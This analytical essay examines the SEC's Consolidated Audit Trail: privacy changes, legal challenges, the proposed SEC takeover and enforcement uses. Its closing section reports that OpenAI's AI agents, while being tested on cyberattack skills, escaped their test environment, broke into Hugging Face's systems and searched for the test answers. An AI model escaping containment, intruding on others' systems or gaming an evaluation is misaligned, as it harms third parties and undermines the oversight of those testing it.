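Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed removing the names. It argued that identifying customers quickly was one of the CAT's main purposes and that the SEC could protect privacy without giving this up. It also pointed out that criminals could steal the same information from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that it could at least remove the risk created by the CAT. This is a fair answer, since one database covering every broker's customers would be much more valuable to criminals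 than any one broker's records.

The effect on investigators depends on where they start. Those who have a suspicious trade and want a name can ask the broker. The SEC says this can take materially longer than searching the CAT but generally does not hold up an investigation. The delay would matter more in an emergency, such as reconstructing a market crash or stopping a fraud before the money disappears.

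Starting with a name is much harder. Suppose someone tells the SEC that a neighbor has been trading on inside information, and gives the neighbor's name and address. Investigators used to be able to search the CAT for those details and find the neighbor's CCID. Now they need the neighbor's Social Security number or the name of a broker. Without either, they may have to send what the SEC calls a "scattershot" request to many of the 1,768 brokers that report to the CAT. The SEC admits that investigators might decide this is impractical, but it expects such cases to be rare.

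Names also helped regulators find mistakes in the codes. If Elm swaps two digits in a customer's Social Security number, the CAT may give that customer a second CCID, and the investigator will see only some of the trades. Searching by name could reveal both codes. The SEC thinks these errors are rare for Americans but more likely for foreign customers, who may show a passport at one broker and a residence permit at another. Someone deliberately spreading trades across brokers could exploit this.

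Companies present a similar problem. CAT LLC said regulators could still identify them through legal entity identifiers, standard codes for companies and other organizations. But by its own figures, only 37,627 of the 4.2 million US legal entities in the CAT (under 1%) had one. To identify the rest, regulators usually have to ask a broker.

FINRA's support is the best evidence that regulators can manage without the names. It uses the CAT every day, yet it told the SEC that it did not need to collect names and addresses in advance to oversee the market effectively. It said most of the benefit comes from the linked trading data. The NYSE group also supported the change, but said its exchanges had gone back to sending brokers blue sheet requests after the SEC relaxed the rules in February 2025.

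Those requests also create a security problem. FIF says one blue sheet response can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, attached to particular trades. In 2024, before the SEC removed any names from the CAT, it made 5,109 requests, which led to 201,605 letters to brokers. If the number of requests rises, some of the risk will move from the CAT to the files regulators receive from brokers.

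FIF and SIFMA have each proposed a replacement in which a regulator would send a broker the account codes from the CAT and get back only the customer details it needed. FIF wants FINRA to run the system, while SIFMA would send the requests through the CAT. The SEC has encouraged the idea, and CAT LLC said in March 2026 that FINRA was considering how to build one.

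## Legal authority for the database and the SEC's plan to take it over

No court appears to have ruled on whether the CAT itself is lawful. The Eleventh Circuit left the question open when it struck down the funding order in 2025, and opponents have raised it again in the new case. Twelve members of Congress filed a brief supporting them, as did the Cato Institute (2026). Twenty-four states also want the court to throw out the SEC's latest funding order, according to a brief from the Arkansas Attorney General.

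Critics say Congress never authorized the database, that collecting everyone's trades is an unreasonable search, and that the fees bypass Congress's control of public money. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself and pay for it from its own budget. That would address the complaint about fees, but the government would then hold the records directly.

### What Congress authorized

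*Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, Hagerty and colleagues, 2026) relies on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a federal agency must show clear authorization from Congress, rather than general wording in an old law, before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance.

They first have to show that the CAT is important enough for the doctrine to apply. They say it has cost about $1 billion so far, costs about $150 million a year to run, and takes in nearly 800 billion records a day. They also point to political opposition from both sides. Republican senators wrote to the SEC about foreign spying in 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union warned about privacy the same year, and eight state attorneys general complained in 2023.

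The economic part of this argument is fairly weak. Cotton and colleagues call the CAT's scope "staggering", a word they take from the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. That sum is more than 400 times what they say the CAT has cost. They expect brokers to spend billions more on compliance, but the total would still be far below $430 billion.

The brief's privacy argument is stronger. The CAT tracks the trades of tens of millions of people, most of whom are not suspected of any wrongdoing. But the brief exaggerates the CAT's reach when it says the system covers every transaction and investor in American securities markets. The CAT excludes bonds and ordinary mutual funds, which many Americans use to save for retirement.

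Cotton and colleagues next argue that Congress did not clearly approve such a system. The main law is Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress passed in 1975 to create a national market system. Its aims include efficient trading, fair competition, and better access to price information for brokers, dealers and investors. Cotton and colleagues say the CAT serves none of these aims, because it sends information about investors to the SEC's enforcement staff.

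But Section 11A also lets the SEC require SROs to act jointly in "planning, developing, operating, or regulating" the national market system. Catching a trader who spreads fake orders across several exchanges is surely part of regulating that system. Cotton and colleagues quote this phrase but summarize the section as a power to distribute market data and promote competition, leaving out regulation.

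Section 17 of the same law also lets the SEC require exchanges and brokers to keep records, hand over copies, and file the reports it considers necessary to protect investors. The SEC's rule on electronic blue sheets, which is based on this section, lets it demand trading records, including customers' names. The SEC requests blue sheets when it has a reason to look, whereas the CAT collects a record of every order in advance.

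Cotton and colleagues say that the SEC built nothing like the CAT in the nearly 50 years after Section 11A became law. They overlook OATS and the options exchanges' joint audit trail. But both were much smaller, didn't follow individual customers across brokers, and grew out of settlements with the SEC, so they are little evidence of what Congress authorized.

The SEC has a strong case for requiring a linked record of orders, because supervising trading is its job and Congress gave it broad powers over exchanges' and brokers' records. Its case for tracking every customer is weaker. Cotton and colleagues say the agency has admitted it cannot point to "express authorization for CAT by Congress", though an agency needs such authorization only if the major questions doctrine applies.

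Congress's inaction since then doesn't settle much either. Members introduced bills on investors' personal information in 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the first three failed to become law. Critics can argue that Congress never approved the CAT, while the SEC can argue that Congress has known about it for years and let it continue.

### Whether collecting everyone's trades is a search

Critics of the CAT argue that the whole system violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. They say people's trading records are private because they show how someone saves, what risks they take and sometimes what causes they support. The SEC makes brokers report these records without a warrant or any suspicion that the customer has committed a crime.

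The SEC probably can't defeat the Fourth Amendment argument by pointing out that CAT LLC is privately owned. The amendment can apply to a private company that collects information on the government's orders, and the SEC ordered the SROs to build the CAT.

The SEC's best answer is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no constitutional right to privacy in information they give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court let investigators obtain a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it reached much the same conclusion about the phone numbers a person dials. An investor who sends an order to a broker likewise gives the broker the information in that order.

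The Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Court held 5–4 that they generally needed a warrant, even though the phone companies held the records. It stressed how much the records revealed, how completely they covered a person's movements, and how little choice people had about creating them, since almost everyone carries a phone.

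The CAT has some of the same features. It covers every reportable order, the CCID links each customer's orders, and an investigator can search years of trading at once. But the Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place. A trading history reveals much less about someone's daily life than a map of their movements does. It is also easier to avoid buying stocks than to avoid carrying a phone.

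A recent case about cryptocurrency comes closer. The Internal Revenue Service obtained records on more than 14,000 customers of the exchange Coinbase, and one of them sued, arguing that *Carpenter* protected his transactions. In 2024 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and compared the records to the bank records in *Miller*. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal the next year. The ruling helps the SEC, although the IRS had first obtained a judge's approval and was looking at a group of customers it suspected of underpaying tax, while the SEC collects everyone's trades without going to a judge.

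In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring every bank to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader requirement would raise serious constitutional questions. The CAT has no minimum trade size, so it includes even an investor who buys one share.

Brokers can also object that the records belong to them. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over information about their hosts every month, because the companies had Fourth Amendment rights in their business records. Brokers would find it harder to win, because courts give the government more freedom to inspect industries with a long history of close regulation, and brokers have had to let the SEC inspect their records since the 1930s.

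Under current law, the SEC would probably win a general challenge to the collection of trades. A challenge to its use of the CCID might do better. An order history for one stock on one day looks like an ordinary business record, but three years of a named person's trades at every broker looks more like the kind of record that worried the Court in *Carpenter*. The decision to stop collecting names helps the SEC because its staff usually need another step to learn whose trades they are reading.

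Cotton and colleagues quote two justices' separate opinions in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, to argue that surveillance on this scale is a decision for Congress. In their main argument, they don't ask the Eleventh Circuit to find a Fourth Amendment violation.

### The power of the purse

The Constitution lets the government spend money from the Treasury only when Congress appropriates it by law. Critics argue that the SEC got around this rule by having exchanges and brokers pay a private company for an expensive enforcement tool, instead of asking Congress for the money. Cotton and colleagues say this makes the CAT "effectively immune" from the oversight that usually comes with public spending.

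The obvious reply is that brokers and exchanges pay CAT LLC, which pays its suppliers, so no money leaves the Treasury. Governments often make businesses pay for records and inspections that help enforce the law, and FINRA has long charged its members for policing them. A broad ruling against the CAT's fees could also endanger FINRA's fees.

Cotton and colleagues seem less sure of their argument about funding than of the one about authorization. In their headings, they write that the major questions doctrine "forecloses" the CAT but that its funding only "raises questions" under the Constitution's clauses on taxes and appropriations. The Supreme Court has also taken a broad view of what counts as an appropriation. In 2024 it upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve, because Congress had passed a law naming the source and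 the purpose. The critics can fairly say that Congress passed no such law for the CAT.

They also call the fees a tax, which only Congress can impose. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that sues federal agencies, supported the 2025 challenge and describes the cost passed on to investors as "an unlegislated tax" (NCLA 2025). Courts tend to treat a payment as a fee when the payer gets something in return, and as a tax when the money pays for a public benefit. CAT LLC defends its formula by arguing that the system benefits everyone in the market, which makes the charge sound more like a tax. But brokers arguably get something in return, since they depend on a market that investors trust.

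### Davidson v. Atkins

In April 2024, investors and a conservative think tank sued the SEC in the federal court for the Western District of Texas on behalf of the millions of investors whose trades are in the CAT. They accused the agency of collecting those investors' private information illegally. The case, *Davidson v. Atkins*, goes beyond who pays for the system, so the court could rule on whether the collection itself is legal.

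The lawsuit has moved slowly. The SEC asked the judge to pause it in June 2025, arguing that changes to the CAT might make it unnecessary, according to Law360's docket page, *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. Law360 also reported that the think tank asked the judge in January 2026 not to allow any more delay. The case was on hold until July 2026, and the judge had apparently not ruled on whether the CAT is lawful by early December.

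The SEC was partly right about the changes. It permanently ended the reporting of names and addresses in January 2026, after making it optional for US individuals in February 2025. But brokers still report each customer's trades, and the CCID still connects them, so the plaintiffs still have substantial grounds for complaint.

They may also have sued too late and in the wrong court. The Securities Exchange Act requires most challenges to SEC rules of this kind to be filed in a federal appeals court within 60 days after the SEC issues the rule. The SEC issued Rule 613 in 2012. If the SEC replaces it, opponents will have 60 days to challenge the new rule in an appeals court. The SEC's proposal could therefore make the Texas case unnecessary and let critics bring a new one without these procedural problems.

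### From a request for comments to a takeover

The SEC's April 2026 concept release asked for comments on what the CAT should collect, who should run and pay for it, and how to balance regulators' needs against privacy and civil liberties. It did not propose any rules. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reported that the SEC had received 243 comments.

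SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to take over funding the CAT immediately by including its full cost in the agency's annual budget request to Congress. It then wanted the SEC to end the CAT NMS Plan and control the system directly. According to Legis1, FINRA, Citadel Securities, Nasdaq, Cboe and the smaller exchange company MEMX also supported funding the CAT through Congress.

These firms disagree about much else, including how to split the current bill. They can agree on this because each would stop paying CAT LLC. They may still be right, but that shared interest makes their agreement weaker evidence that the SEC would run the system well.

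The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would change the CAT's funding, rescind Rule 613 and check whether it had enough resources to oversee the CAT (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The formal proposal followed on 20 November. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* (Randall, 2026) describes its main parts.

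| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Rule 613 | Rule 17a-26 |
| Who is responsible for the system | The SROs, through CAT LLC | The SEC |
| Where firms send reports | FINRA CAT, on behalf of the SROs | The SEC or an organization it chooses |
| Who pays to run it | SROs and brokers | The SEC, with money from Congress |
| What firms report | Order events and customer codes | Substantially the same information |

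Brokers might notice little difference from day to day. If the SEC chose FINRA CAT to receive the reports, as SIFMA has suggested, the same contractor could keep running the same database for the SEC instead of the exchanges.

Rule 17a-26 would also change the CAT's legal basis. Rule 613 requires the exchanges and FINRA to act together and to make their members report. The new rule would order exchanges, FINRA and brokers to report directly. Its number places it with the SEC's rules under Section 17, next to the blue sheet rule. Section 17 fits the CAT better because it covers records and reports, and the SEC would no longer have to explain how a surveillance system helps distribute market data. The major questions problem would remain, since Section 17 doesn't mention a database of everyone's orders either.

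Randall also reports that the plan aims to remove more than $100 million a year in operating costs. This figure may mostly describe cuts that the SROs have already made, because the 2026 budget of $147 million is $101 million less than the budget they first approved for 2025. New savings of $100 million would remove more than two-thirds of the 2026 budget.

### Accountability and money

The takeover would fix the most obvious fault in the current arrangement, which is that the SEC doesn't pay for the requirements it sets. Paying for them would give it a reason to weigh their cost. Congress could question the SEC's chairman about the spending, and nobody would have to work out whether the exchanges or the SEC had caused an overrun.

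The incentive would still be incomplete, because brokers would go on paying for their own staff and software, and those costs would not appear in the SEC's budget. Suppose a new field costs the SEC $1 million a year to store and costs brokers $30 million to collect. The SEC would budget only for the $1 million, although it would have to consider the brokers' $30 million in its economic analysis.

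The SROs would also lose their role as a check on the SEC. They have often been slow and self-interested, but they pressed the SEC to drop requirements that cost a lot and helped investigators little. Under the proposal, the SEC would not only use the data but also decide what to collect and run the system. Brokers could still comment on rule changes and sue over them.

If Congress funded the CAT, much or all of the money would probably come from the securities industry rather than taxpayers. Section 31 of the Exchange Act requires the SEC to recover its annual budget through fees on sales of securities. Exchanges and FINRA pay these fees and usually pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to customers. Unless Congress changes that law, adding the CAT to the SEC's budget would raise the fees.

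The costs would be distributed differently, however, because Section 31 fees depend on the dollar value of a sale, while the Executed Share Model bases fees on the number of shares. A sale of 100 shares at $500 and a sale of 2,500 shares at $20 are both worth $50,000. They would incur the same fee under Section 31, but the second currently incurs 25 times as much in CAT fees. The change would help firms that trade large numbers of low-priced shares.

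Funding the CAT through congressional appropriations would largely answer the complaint that it bypasses Congress's control of spending. It might also help the SEC show that Congress approves of the system, especially if a spending law mentioned the CAT by name. A larger lump sum for the SEC would help much less, because courts are reluctant to infer major new powers from a budget.

Congress could also refuse to pay. The SEC's budget has been a little over $2 billion in recent years, and the CAT would add about 7 percent. Several of the people who would decide already oppose it. Hagerty leads the Senate subcommittee that writes the SEC's budget. Tim Scott and French Hill, who lead the committees that oversee the agency in the Senate and the House, signed the same brief. Committee posts may change when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but the CAT will still need money every year.

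A temporary loss of funding could also disrupt the database. In autumn 2025 the federal government shut down for 43 days because Congress had not passed a budget, and the SEC worked with a small fraction of its staff. If that happened after a takeover, brokers could keep their reports and send them later, so the data need not be lost. But regulators might have to wait weeks to see it unless the SEC had already paid its contractor or could use an exception for essential work. If CAT LLC runs short of money now, it can use its reserve or borrow from the SROs.

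### The government as owner of the records

The American Securities Association has welcomed the proposal. Its president, Chris Iacovella, told Randall's publication that the CAT had been a "honeypot" of investors' information and had exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. This is a strange reason to support the proposal, because firms would send substantially the same information directly to the government.

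The association has better reasons to like the plan. It would end the fees the association is fighting in court. It would also give Congress an easy way to limit the CAT, because a single sentence in a spending law could stop the SEC from using money to create customer codes. The association has lobbied Washington about the system all year, reporting $90,000 of lobbying in the second quarter and $70,000 in the third in filings that mention the CAT, according to Legis1.

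An SEC takeover of the database would simplify the Fourth Amendment issue in a way that could hurt the agency, because its lawyers could no longer argue that a private company holds the data and that regulators look at it only when they need to. If an appeals court were inclined to extend *Carpenter* to financial records, a case about a federal database of everyone's trades would be a natural opportunity.

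Direct ownership would also bring some protections. Federal agencies' information systems must meet government security standards, and their inspectors general can investigate misuse. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share records they look up by a person's name or assigned number. It might apply to the CCID, but it has many exceptions for investigations. The SEC's record with its own systems, including the EDGAR hack, is a reason to check how well these protections would work before moving the database.

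### What would happen to the exchanges and FINRA

The exchanges and FINRA would still have to police their members after losing control of the database. FINRA has relied on the CAT since it retired its own audit trail in 2021, and FINRA (2026) told the SEC in June that the system plays an "essential role" in oversight. If an SRO couldn't see trading on other exchanges, a trader could hide a scheme from it by splitting the scheme among several exchanges, as was possible in 2010.

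Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for all SROs. They have reason to worry, because the SEC might find it easier to give FINRA full access and let the exchanges see only what happens in their own markets. FINRA already does a lot of surveillance for the exchanges and would not compete with them for orders. But an exchange that is still legally responsible for its members needs some way to check on them, even if it hires FINRA to do the work. A sensible rule would give every SRO access for regulation and cut off any that used the data for business.

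The SROs also want to recover money they lent CAT LLC. Brokers still owe part of the first round of past costs, and the SROs have not yet charged them for costs incurred since 2022. If the SEC takes over before CAT LLC collects those fees, the SROs may have to accept a loss or persuade Congress to pay for past years that it never agreed to fund.

SIFMA (2026) supported the proposal soon after the SEC published it. Other firms have until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. Brokers stop paying in March 2028, halfway through the federal budget year that begins in October 2027. The White House would normally send Congress its request for that year in February 2027, so to avoid a gap in funding, the SEC may have to ask for the money within weeks of receiving the comments, before it has decided whether to adopt the rule.

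## What the audit trail has helped regulators find out

Regulators use the CAT to reconstruct unusual market events, catch misconduct that spans several brokers or exchanges, and study the market before writing rules. There are public examples of all three uses, but very few overall figures.

Comparing the CAT with the records of 2010 overstates its improvement, because the older tools had gotten better by the time brokers began reporting to the CAT in 2020. OATS had expanded to all exchange-listed stocks, and FINRA combined it with data from the exchanges. FINRA says combining the data took a separate agreement with each exchange and a lot of work to make the records usable. Options still had their own audit trail, and neither system tracked customers across brokers.

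### The GameStop report

In January 2021, shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game stores, soared as individual investors bought them and encouraged one another online. Many professional investors had sold the stock short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A popular theory was that the rising price forced these short sellers to buy, which pushed the price up further in what traders call a short squeeze.

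SEC staff used CAT data to examine the GameStop episode and published a report in October 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that the number of accounts trading GameStop had grown from 10,000 to almost 900,000 in a few weeks. Three brokers (Robinhood, TD Ameritrade and E*Trade) handled 66 percent of individual accounts' trading in GameStop options, according to Jim Hamilton Blog (2021). Staff would have had to ask every broker that might have handled the stock if they had used blue sheets to count accounts across the whole market.

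The law firm Goodwin (2021) was unimpressed and called the report little more than a secondhand retelling of events. This undersells the data, but the report's most important claim was about cause. The staff concluded that enthusiasm for the stock had kept the price rising for weeks, and that purchases by short sellers had not. They tested the role of short sellers in four steps:

1. They added up each account's purchases and sales from 24 December 2020, when their CAT sample began, to estimate its average position as of 15 January.
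2. They kept the accounts with negative positions, leaving out market makers and high-frequency traders.
3. From these they took the half with the largest short positions.
4. They measured how much those accounts bought between 19 January and 5 February.

Joshua Mitts and five colleagues disputed the result in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (2022). Their strongest objection is to the first step, which treats every account as if it held nothing on 23 December. Suppose a fund sold 500,000 borrowed shares on 10 December and bought back 20,000 in early January. The sample would show only the purchase, so the fund would appear to own 20,000 shares and drop out at the second step. If it bought the other 480,000 in late January, the staff would not count those as purchases by a short seller.

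The critics also objected that the staff had counted accounts instead of customers. A fund with short positions at four brokers would appear as four smaller short sellers, some of which might fall into the half that the staff left out. The critics found it odd that the staff had not used the CCID, but brokers had not yet started sending the customer details that FINRA CAT needs to create it.

Another dispute was about options. A market maker that sells a call option, which gives the right to buy a stock, usually buys some of the stock to protect itself. If the price rises, it has to buy more, which can push the price higher still. Traders call this a gamma squeeze. The staff found no evidence of one, because most of the growth was in put options, which give the right to sell, and market makers were buying calls rather than selling them. Mitts and colleagues replied that puts can have the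 same effect. A market maker that sells a put protects itself by shorting the stock, then buys some of it back as the price rises and the put loses value.

Both sides could accept the staff's trading figures and still disagree about what moved the price. The critics admitted that they could not measure the size of either squeeze without the SEC's nonpublic data.

An ordinary CAT report does not include the reason for a purchase, which is part of the difficulty. In 2022 the SEC proposed a "buy to cover" mark for purchases that close a short position, in a release reposted by regalert.today. The mark would have let staff count short sellers' purchases directly if firms applied it correctly, but the SEC left it out of the final rule in 2023.

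### Catching traders who use several brokers

The clearest enforcement example is a spoofing case from December 2024. Spoofing means placing orders without intending to trade on them. The SEC (2024) found that Zachary Stevenson, a Florida trader, did this from April 2022 to January 2024 in securities that few people traded. He would take a position, wait a few minutes, and place orders that narrowed the gap between the best prices to buy and sell. Then he would close the position at the improved price and cancel the orders. Without admitting or denying the findings, he agreed to give up $381,718 in profits and pay interest and a $150,000 penalty.

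Blue sheets would have shown Stevenson's trades but left out the canceled orders. Market data feeds would have shown those orders moving the price, but not who placed them. The CAT contains the trades and the canceled orders under the same account code. According to the SEC, the case began when its own data analysts used CAT records to uncover the scheme.

Stevenson sometimes used accounts at different brokers, and some were in other people's names. The CCID helps link one person's accounts across brokers, but an account in a friend's name gets the friend's code. The SEC's announcement does not explain how its staff connected those accounts. The same pattern of orders kept appearing in them, which may have been a clue.

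The CAT's precise timestamps are more useful in front-running cases, in which someone trades ahead of a large order. In December 2022 the SEC (2022) accused Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a big asset manager, of telling an associate, Alan Williams, about the firm's trades before they happened. It said the two had made at least $47 million and that staff had used the CAT to uncover Williams's trading. Blue sheets could usually show only that Williams and the asset manager had traded the same stock on the same day, as thousands of other people may have. CAT data can show whether one person repeatedly bought minutes before the firm did, or while it was still filling a series of large orders.

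But the alleged scheme began in 2016, and brokers did not start reporting to the CAT until June 2020, so investigators must have relied on other records for almost four years of it. In a similar case, the SEC accused a trader named Wygovsky of using relatives' accounts to trade ahead of clients more than 600 times between 2015 and 2021. *SEC catches front-running schemer with sophisticated data analytics tools*, a FinanceFeeds article, quotes an SEC official who credited the agency's data analysis but did not name the CAT. His staff may have used the CAT anyway, but the case makes it harder to tell how much it adds to the SEC's other tools.

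FINRA gives better evidence for the value of the CCID. It told the SEC in June 2026 that the code had exposed coordinated trading through accounts at different brokers when nothing else in the audit trail connected the accounts. It also said that some trading looked suspicious when it examined each account separately but made sense once the code let it see the customer's other accounts, so it closed the matter without sending questions to brokers. FINRA did not say how often either happened.

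### Research for new rules

In December 2022 the SEC proposed four sets of changes to stock trading and relied heavily on CAT data to justify them. One question was whether individual investors get good prices when their brokers send orders to wholesalers, large trading firms that often pay brokers for the business. Trading firms' public reports mostly gave monthly averages, but with the CAT, SEC economists could follow each order from broker to wholesaler and compare its price with those available elsewhere at that moment. They estimated that the lack of open competition for these orders cost investors about $1.5 billion a year.

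Outsiders cannot check such estimates, as SIFMA complains in *Government in the Dark*. In February 2023, SIFMA asked for an anonymized version of the data. The SEC put the request in a queue that would take three years or more, and adopted the first of the four proposals in March 2024. SIFMA argues that federal law entitles the public to see the data behind a proposed rule in time to comment on it.

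SIFMA's members include firms that stood to lose business under the proposals, but the objection is sound. The SEC also has a good reason for secrecy, because exact times and quantities can identify traders even without their names. It could still publish its computer code and more detailed summaries, or let outside economists run their own tests inside a secure system. SIFMA has offered to help design such an arrangement.

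Jaime Lizarraga, then an SEC commissioner, cited this kind of research in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model* (2023) as a benefit the SEC was already getting from an unfinished system. The SEC later adopted a second of the four proposals and withdrew the other two in 2025, including the one behind the $1.5 billion estimate. The research clearly influenced the SEC's proposals, but that does not show whether the resulting rules helped investors.

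### What anyone can count

Regulators often say that the CAT is essential. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the March order that restored brokers' fees, states that the SEC and the SROs rely on it to oversee the market. Even Commissioner Uyeda, who voted against the fees in 2023, accepted in his *Statement on Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model* that the data can help regulators detect manipulation and reconstruct market events. Neither statement measures how much the CAT improves regulators' work.

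| Measure | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Users | The system must support at least 3,000 in total, but there seems to be no regular count of actual users |
| Searches | FINRA CAT logs them but does not appear to publish totals |
| Time saved | Regulators describe faster work without giving before-and-after figures |
| Requests to brokers | FINRA says it needs fewer, but the SEC still made 5,109 blue sheet requests in 2024 |
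| Cases brought | Separate announcements, apparently with no complete list |

Regulators' reliance on the CAT is weak evidence that it improved on OATS, the system it replaced. In its April 2026 review, the SEC noted that the CAT is now regulators' only source of order records from across the market. With OATS gone, losing the CAT would badly hamper regulators even if it were no better than OATS.

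Critics say nobody has shown that the benefits are worth the cost. In Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025), the securities lawyer Brenda Hamilton said that the SEC had dealt with market problems efficiently before the CAT and does not depend on it alone. Her claim about efficiency is hard to reconcile with the five months that staff spent collecting data on the Flash Crash. Other critics would object to the CAT whatever its benefits. When the SEC asked which uses the CAT had to support, CEI, a free-market think tank, replied that a better question was how the database exceeds the agency's powers and threatens people's rights.

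The sums in the known cases look small beside the CAT's cost. If the SEC's accusations are right, Billimek, Williams and Stevenson made a little over $47 million between them, while the CAT cost $214 million to run in 2024 alone. But these are only the cases in which the SEC chose to mention the CAT, and punishing wrongdoers is only part of its purpose. It may also deter traders who expect regulators to see a fraud, though nobody can count the frauds it prevents. It also helps regulators reconstruct a crash quickly, which has no visible benefit in a year without one.

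To cover its cost, the CAT would have to produce benefits worth roughly 70 cents for every $1 million of stock traded. CAT LLC's latest budget for 2026 is $147 million. According to FINRA, an average of $828.1 billion of exchange-listed stock changed hands each day in 2025, or about $209 trillion over 252 trading days.

$147 million ÷ $209 trillion ≈ 70 cents per $1 million traded

The CAT would therefore cover its operating costs if it saved investors an extra 70 cents for every $1 million of stock they traded. That figure leaves out what brokers spend on reporting, and would rise to nearly $8 if they spent ten times as much as CAT LLC. Even $8 is small enough to be plausible, but regulators have not shown that the CAT achieves either saving.

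Regulators could produce better evidence without revealing anyone's trades. The SEC could report how many investigations began with a lead from CAT data. It could also hold an unannounced drill to time how long staff take to rebuild the order books for a hundred stocks on a past trading day.

### Running 6 May 2010 again

If the trading of 6 May 2010 happened again with today's CAT in place, exchanges and brokers would report that afternoon's orders by 8 a.m. on Friday 7 May. Under the timetable in the 2016 plan, regulators would have corrected and linked records by Thursday 13 May. In 2010, the SEC and CFTC published their preliminary findings on 18 May, when the SEC was still months away from having a usable set of order books.

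The amount of data would not be a problem. The SEC eventually gathered 5.3 billion records, which is less than 1 percent of what the CAT took in on an average trading day in 2024. Investigators could see which firms withdrew their offers to buy, in which stocks and when. They could also check whether a customer who stopped buying stocks was trading options at another broker. Interpreting the data would still take time, but they could start within days.

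Regulators would not find the sale of 75,000 stock-index futures at the center of the official account, because the CAT does not cover futures. The gap would also distort their view of the stock market. Suppose a trading firm buys 100 futures contracts from the large seller and immediately sells 50,000 shares of a fund that tracks the same index. The two trades roughly cancel out, so the firm is not betting that prices will rise or fall. The CAT would contain only the sale of the fund, so an investigator might conclude that the firm expected the market to fall.

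The CFTC could supply the futures records, as it did in 2010. But CAT order IDs and customer codes do not cover the futures market, so staff would have to match firms by name and trades by time. That should be enough to follow a loss of buyers that developed over minutes. But it would often fail to show which market moved first in a sudden burst of trading, because a broker's clock can be off by 50 milliseconds, and a signal can travel from the futures exchange's computers near Chicago to the stock exchanges' computers in New Jersey in under 10.

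Firms would report substantially the same data as they do now under the SEC's November 2026 proposal, according to Legis1, so the audit trail would apparently still leave out futures. Adding them would probably require the CFTC's cooperation or a new law, because the SEC does not regulate the futures market.

Even a complete record of the futures market did not settle what caused the crash. *Who Pays and How Much?*, a blog post from the law firm Norris McLaughlin, says that investigators later traced the crash to abusive trading in London. The trader was Navinder Sarao. The CFTC had finished its analysis of the main contract by July 2010, but US authorities did not charge him until 2015. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing in the futures market, which established that he had placed deceptive orders but not that they caused the crash. The official report had blamed a different seller's program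 for setting it off.

### Sequence, cause and intent

The CAT records some causes. In the earlier example, Birch sent 600 shares to North because Alder had passed on a customer's order, and the firms reported that connection. When firms haven't reported a link between two orders, the only connection the CAT shows is their timing. If a pension fund sells shares a second after a hedge fund does, the hedge fund's sale may have prompted the pension fund's, or both funds may have reacted to the same news about Greek debt.

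Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations. If the clocks are accurate enough, a wave of cancellations at 2:46 p.m. cannot explain a fall in prices at 2:44. To show that a large sale caused the fall, investigators also have to estimate what would have happened without it. They might look at days when traders were equally nervous and someone sold a similar amount, but prices held steady. SEC staff studying GameStop reasoned similarly when they observed that the price stayed high after short sellers' purchases should have tailed off. This is decent evidence that those purchases were not needed to keep the price up, but much weaker evidence about how much they contributed to the initial surge.

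Trading programs add another difficulty because order records show what a program did but not its instructions. According to the official report on the Flash Crash, the large seller's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. As frightened traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. Someone studying the orders might have guessed this rule if they saw the program sell 9,000 contracts when volume was 100,000 and 18,000 when volume was 200,000. But to learn whether the program also had a minimum price that the market never reached, they would have needed its settings or an honest answer from the people who chose them.

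Intent raises a similar problem in spoofing cases, since canceling an order is legal and very common. In a complaint against Frank Cerisano Jr., the SEC (2026) alleges that for about four years he placed orders he did not intend to execute. A repeated pattern can support such a claim. Suppose an honest trader happens to cancel an order just after closing a position one time in ten. If each occasion is independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. But a trader whose software automatically cancels all open orders after closing a position would produce the same pattern every time without intending to deceive anyone.

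Investigators also look for evidence outside the order records. The law firm Constantine Cannon describes a spoofing case in which the SEC had a minute-by-minute timeline of Mingran Wang's orders and trades. The SEC alleged that Wang kept notes and detailed instructions for the scheme on his computer, and that he told postal inspectors he had tried to "walk the price up" to his advantage.

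## What a shared record of AI activity would have to contain

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. The intruder was a group of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by, for example, running code or using online services. The company announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, enough to reconstruct a timeline, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

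The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. They had escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. Four days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in affected its own data.

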